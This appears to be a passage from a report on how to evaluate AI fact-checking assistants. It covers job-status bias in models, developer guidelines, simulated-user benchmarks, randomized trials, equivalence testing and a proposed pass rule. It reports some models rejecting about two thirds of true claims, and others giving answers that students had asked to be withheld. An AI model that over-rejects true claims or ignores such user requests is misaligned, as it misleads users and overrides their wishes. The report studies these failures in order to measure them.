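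In the other model, OLMo-2 32B, the researchers traced the change to supervised fine-tuning. The model recognized posters' jobs equally well before and after fine-tuning, but a lower-status job went from nudging it slightly towards "true" to nudging it slightly towards "false". Final verdicts barely changed, and at each stage about 2% of matched pairs received different verdicts. The researchers searched 866,138 training conversations but did not find the cause.

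On October 10, 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran a similar test on seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None gave lower-status posters lower trust scores than higher-status posters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them slightly higher, by 0.62 points out of 100.

The same test showed a much larger problem. Without profiles, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 68% to 70% of true claims as false. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted only about 6% of false claims, which puts d′ and c both at roughly 1. They told true claims from false ones about as well as the unaided user in the earlier example, but had a far higher threshold for accepting a claim.

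Both models had to answer only "True" or "False", with reasoning switched off and no sources to consult, so these figures do not measure how an assistant that can search would perform. They still show why a developer should check the threshold first. A bias of less than one percentage point is worth fixing, but wrongly rejecting two thirds of true claims would do far more harm to posters of every class.

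### What developers' own guidelines ask for

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model's values and conduct. Azar (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to create example data and rank answers. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) call a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems to follow.

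| | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (as published in February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Be truthful and do not deceive | Do not lie or flatter |
| Uncertainty | Be calibrated, and do not avoid a clear answer out of cowardice | Express uncertainty |
| Users' own reasoning | Do not manipulate | Help users make their own decisions, without steering them towards an agenda |

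The first column follows a third-party summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*. The second draws on OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and on the list of rules in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

The two documents largely agree, and both rule out some behavior that a belief reward alone would permit. An assistant that invents a statistic to convince someone of the truth breaks the honesty rules, even if the user's belief becomes more accurate. An assistant is also poorly calibrated if it has read the council's notice and still says only that it would "be careful with posts like this", because it is expressing more uncertainty than it has. The constitution treats excessive caution as just as real a risk as harm or dishonesty.

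They differ more in how firmly the rules apply. Most of the Model Spec consists of defaults that OpenAI lets developers and users change within fixed limits. This flexibility is useful for fiction or debate practice, but a company building a fact-checking tool should make sure its instructions do not weaken the defaults on honesty and uncertainty.

General principles also leave much to interpretation. "Express uncertainty" could produce a precise account of what is unknown or a disclaimer on every answer. A developer could therefore add more specific instructions, such as these:

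> Do not assume a claim is false just because someone asks about it. Search before judging anything that may have happened after your training. Say "true" as readily as "false" when the evidence is equally strong. Emotional or persuasive wording does not make a claim false, and neither does the poster's job. If you find no evidence, say whether you would have expected to find any.

This wording is untested. Gemini's response to the list of strategies is a good reason to test the wording on true and false claims, with and without each of its sentences, before relying on it.

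## How should the assistant be tested?

Developers should first test the assistant alone, then run a randomized trial with users, and keep testing after release. The trial should measure whether users' belief in true claims falls, including claims they never asked about. A small trial may find no significant fall even if the assistant is doing harm. To rule harm out, developers must decide in advance how large a fall would matter and recruit enough people to detect it, which could mean thousands in each group.

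### Testing the model alone

The first test needs true, false and mixed claims. The true and false ones should match in topic, recency and plausibility, because any difference gives the model a shortcut. If all the true claims are recent, for example, a model may reject them only because it has no information about them.

Developers can ask people to rate how plausible each claim seems without looking it up, then pair true and false claims with similar ratings. A model can't score well on these pairs by accepting whatever sounds likely. Because the claims are matched this way, people's unaided d′ on them would also be close to zero. The trial with users therefore needs a different set of claims, with the ordinary range of plausibility.

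Claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence need a separate score because models do much worse on them. Churina and colleagues tested a system called Althea on real claims from fact-checking organizations, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Althea scored 0.68 on supported claims and 0.80 on refuted ones, but only 0.23 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. The three systems they compared it with scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on those claims.

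Developers should report separately how often the assistant rejects true claims, how often it accepts false ones, and how often it answers "unsure" to each kind. With 400 true claims, they could measure a wrongful rejection rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. They should run each claim through the finished product several times, with its usual search and routing, because Lai found that verdicts can change between identical runs.

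### Benchmarks with simulated users

Some benchmarks test how assistants behave in conversation. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on six behaviors, including correcting misinformation and encouraging learning. For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model, o3, graded the replies by deducting points from ten.

In the misinformation test, the user sends a paragraph containing many facts, one of them false, and makes no particular request. The average score was 39.6%, and xAI's models scored highest, at 50.6%. The typical reply from other companies' models neither repeated the falsehood nor corrected it. The test is useful because people often mention a false claim while discussing something else. But every paragraph contained an error, so the test can't measure how often an assistant would wrongly "correct" an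 accurate one.

The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5%, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest at 62.0%. The imaginary users, mostly students, had asked for guidance without the answer, but the typical reply gave the answer. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may behave differently. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. For example, an assistant could score well on encouraging learning by withholding every verdict.

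In October 2026, a larger benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), scored ten leading models on 809 measures across 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, but avoided harmful behavior in only 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for harm. In the cases human experts reviewed, the majority agreed with the automated judge 83.3% of the time. Despite its name, the benchmark measures how assistants behave, not how they affect people, because its users are simulated.

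People using a model can get very different results from the model working alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group relying on whatever they would normally use at home did better. The models also scored higher with simulated users than with real people, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated.

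Part of the problem was that people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the first message contained only some of the necessary information. The gap is probably smaller for fact-checking, since a user can paste in the whole claim and the study used older models (GPT-4o and others of its generation). But developers can only measure it by testing the assistant with people.

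### A randomized trial with three groups

The trial should randomly assign people to use the assistant, search the web or get no help. Comparing the assistant with no help shows whether it is useful at all, and comparing it with search shows whether it is better than what people could easily do instead. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found that people using ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than people using Google.

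The developer should recruit all three groups at the same time. Churina and colleagues added their search group later, which is one reason that group's better performance is hard to interpret. Search engines now show AI summaries, so the developer must decide beforehand whether to switch them off. Leaving them on makes the comparison more realistic, but switching them off shows what AI adds to ordinary search.

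*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which 1,147 people researched two of four political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated eight true and eight false statements before and after their research. Their ratings on the two topics they had not researched showed how much ratings would have changed anyway. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, and the effects were similar for both tools.

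Researching the topics also moved people towards progressive views, again by similar amounts in both groups. Without the search group, someone could easily have blamed the shift on political bias in the chatbot.

Each participant should judge a different random selection from a pool of several hundred claims. Recruiting more people cannot make up for having too few claims. In the 2023 experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, the fall in belief after the model wrongly labelled true headlines false was measured on only four headlines, and more participants would not have shown whether it holds for others.

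### What to measure

Guay and colleagues recommend reporting belief in true claims and belief in false claims separately, as well as discernment, the gap between the two. Discernment is the same whether an assistant raises both beliefs by ten points or lowers both by ten. When Guay and colleagues reanalysed seven studies, they found interventions that significantly reduced belief in false claims without improving discernment, because belief in true claims fell equally.

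They also want researchers to state before the experiment how much weight beliefs about true and false claims will each get. Suppose an assistant reduces acceptance of false claims by 12 points and of true claims by 5. If half the claims are true, accuracy rises by 3.5 points. If 95% are true, it falls by 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 12, or about 4.2 points. A developer who chose the weights after seeing the results could report either a benefit or a harm.

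| Outcome | Reason to measure it |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and threshold | To tell better judgement from greater doubt |
| Belief in true and false claims, separately | To see which kind of belief changed |
| Belief after right, unsure and wrong verdicts | To see how much harm the assistant's mistakes do |
| Belief in true claims the user never checked | To detect doubt spreading to other information, as it did in the experiments by Hoes and colleagues |
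| Trust in reliable and unreliable sources, separately | To avoid counting justified distrust as harm |
| Unaided judgement of new claims weeks later | To see whether users learned anything or lost skill |

The effect of wrong verdicts is hard to measure because a good assistant makes few of them. If it is right 95% of the time, someone who checks 20 claims will see one wrong verdict on average. The claims it gets wrong are also likely to be unusual, so researchers should compare users' beliefs about those claims with the control group's.

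A better method is to add a group in which researchers make some verdicts wrong at random, much as Jones and colleagues varied how often their advisor was right. The researchers should tell these participants the correct answers before they leave, and exclude them from the follow-up because that feedback could affect their later judgement.

When an update changes how often the model gives each kind of verdict, developers can estimate the new effect on users from the existing results. They multiply the effect of each kind of verdict by its new frequency and add up the products, as in the earlier comparison of ChatGPT 3.5 with a newer chatbot. This assumes that people respond to each kind of verdict as they did before, so an update that makes the assistant more persuasive needs a new trial.

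A follow-up test should include new claims to measure judgement, because people may answer old ones from memory. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a chatbot in the United States, India and Singapore. It questioned people about photographs with misleading captions before giving a verdict. A week later, Americans who had received any of three kinds of correction had improved relative to the control group on claims they had seen before, but not on new ones. The researchers attribute this to repetition, although people may also have remembered the corrections.

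The chatbot's immediate benefit was only 0.097 standard deviations, with about 1,000 people in each group. By the follow-up, the chatbot group had declined relative to the control group, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The follow-up analysis included only about half of the original participants, too few to settle the question.

### Why "no significant fall" does not mean "no harm"

If the trial finds a small fall in belief in true claims that isn't statistically significant, the assistant may be harmless, or the trial may have been too small to detect the harm. With 50 people in each group, a trial would miss a real fall of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three. A company that wanted a reassuring result could get one by recruiting fewer people.

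This mistake is common. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was not significant.

No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, because results always vary a little by chance, as *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains. A trial can, however, rule out effects large enough to matter. Researchers do this with equivalence testing, a method from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper medicine works as well as an existing one:

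1. Before the trial, choose a bound δ, the smallest change that would matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a fall of δ or more, then test whether they rule out a rise of δ or more. Allow a 5% chance of error in each test.
3. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the data rule out both. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ.

If there is truly no difference, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

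n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here δ is in standard deviations, z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and z₂ is 1.282 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. The required sample is then 17.1/δ² people per group, or about 190 for a bound of 0.3 and 1,710 for a bound of 0.1.

The real requirement is often higher. It rises steeply if the true difference is not zero, according to NIVEDI's online planning tool, *Sample Size Calculator*. If the assistant lowers belief by 0.05 standard deviations, ruling out a fall of 0.1 takes about 4,950 people per group. The developer must also allow for dropout, so the basic requirement of 1,710 becomes about 2,440 if 30% of participants don't return. A developer worried only about a fall can skip the test for a rise, which reduces the basic requirement to 12.4/δ².

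The British trial shows how easily people can misread these results. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to count a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as equivalence. The benefit of researching a topic differed by 0.02 between the chatbot and search groups, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. To support equivalence, the interval would have to fit inside the range they had set. They mistakenly took it as support because it contained the whole range.

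The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that knowledge increased "to almost exactly the same extent" with the chatbot and with search. That is accurate for the averages, but the chatbot's benefit could still have been about 30% smaller than that of search.

### How small should the bound be?

The trial in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* used a bound of 0.3 standard deviations and ruled out changes in belief in true claims larger than about 0.2. That is informative for a short briefing but too loose for an assistant with a billion users. The chatbot that Jaidka and colleagues tested improved accuracy by about 0.1 standard deviations, so an assistant held to a bound of 0.3 could pass while doing harm nearly three times as large as that benefit.

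The table shows what each bound would allow if the share of true claims people accept has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a billion users each read ten true claims a week.

| Bound, in standard deviations | People per group | Fall in acceptance of true claims | Extra true claims rejected per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 4.5 points | 450 million |
| 0.1 | 1,710 | 1.5 points | 150 million |
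| 0.05 | 6,850 | 0.75 points | 75 million |
| 0.02 | 42,800 | 0.3 points | 30 million |

A bound of 0.05 seems reasonable for a product this widely used. Three groups of 6,850 make 20,550 people. Churina and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour, and their median session lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, one session each would cost just under $50,000, which a company with a billion users can afford. Even this bound would allow 75 million extra mistakes a week, so the assistant's benefits would need to clearly outweigh them.

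Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing a bound use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. This makes sense for a university laboratory, but a company could set a small budget and then use this rule to justify an easy test.

The developer should also publish the bound before collecting data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that a bound derived from the results can show which effects the data exclude, but does not strictly establish equivalence.

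### Testing after release

A trial before release can't cover every claim people will ask about, so each month the developer should take a random sample of real questions, remove personal details and have fact-checkers judge the claims without seeing the assistant's answers. The sample should include questions the assistant answered "true" and "unsure" as well as "false", because fact-checkers who examine only the "false" verdicts will miss every false claim the assistant accepted.

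The proportion of false claims among those people ask about will change, for example during an election or epidemic. Suppose an assistant wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and wrongly accepts 7% of false ones, and never answers "unsure". If half the claims are false, it answers "false" 49% of the time, but if 10% are false, it does so 14% of the time, even though its error rates are the same. Developers should therefore track the two error rates, because the share of "false" verdicts depends on what people ask.

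To check for political bias, developers should compare how often the assistant rejects true claims that favor each side, and how often it accepts false ones. This also calls for an equivalence test, which can show that any difference between the sides is smaller than a chosen margin. If the assistant wrongly rejects 5% of each side's true claims, ruling out a difference of three percentage points takes about 900 true claims per side. A monthly sample may be too small, but a developer could combine several months if the model has not changed.

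Some claims will have no agreed answer. In the medical study, three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed unanimously on what the patient should do, and four others independently listed the possible conditions. Similarly, if three fact-checkers independently agree about a claim, it could count towards the error rates. If they don't, it belongs in a separate set, where graders assess whether the assistant described the disagreement fairly. Leaving out disputed claims altogether would make the assistant look more reliable than it is. For recent events, the fact-checkers should also review their answers after a few weeks, when more evidence is available.

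Every major update needs a new test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) cautions that a non-significant difference between two versions of a model often means only that the test was too small. Small changes can also accumulate. If five updates each lower belief in true claims by 0.04 standard deviations, each could pass a test that allows a drop of up to 0.05, yet together they would lower it by 0.2. Developers should therefore compare each new version with a fixed earlier one, as well as with the version it replaces.

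### A possible pass rule

We suggest that an assistant pass only if it meets all six requirements, with the entire confidence interval for each result, not just the average, on the right side of the limit.

| What is tested | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Model alone, on claims with agreed answers | Wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances are both below 5% |
| Political symmetry | Each error rate differs by less than 3 points between the two sides |
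| Users' sensitivity on checked claims | Better than with no help, and less than 0.1 standard deviations worse than with web search |
| Users' belief in true claims they did not check | Less than 0.05 standard deviations lower than with no help |
| Users' trust in reliable sources | Less than 0.05 standard deviations lower than with no help |
| Users' unaided sensitivity on new claims a month later | Less than 0.1 standard deviations lower than with no help |

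Each result can be a pass, a fail or undecided. Isager describes three-sided testing, which checks whether an effect is below, within or above the chosen bounds. If the interval for the effect on belief in unchecked true claims runs from −0.03 to 0.02, the assistant passes that requirement, and if it runs from −0.12 to −0.07, the assistant fails. If it runs from −0.08 to 0.02, the result is undecided and the developer needs more data.

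Requiring an assistant to pass all six tests makes it hard for a harmful one to pass, but a harmless one may also fail by chance. If a harmless assistant had an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would pass all six only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 96% power for each test. For a bound of 0.05, the equivalence formula then gives about 11,200 people per group instead of 6,850.

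All the numerical limits are judgement calls. For health claims, a developer might tolerate more rejections of true claims in exchange for fewer acceptances of false ones, although doubting a true warning can also be dangerous. Allowing the assistant to be slightly worse than web search makes sense only if it saves people time or helps those who would not have searched. Because the developer has an interest in the result, outside experts should decide which sources count as reliable and publish the list before the trial.

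Under the rule, an inconclusive result is a reason not to release the assistant widely yet. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who can pay for a larger trial, rather than on users, who may not notice that they have begun to doubt true claims. A different rule might suit a small charity whose tool serves a few thousand people. The charity may never be able to recruit enough participants to rule out a very small effect, so it could release the tool with a clear statement of what remains untested.
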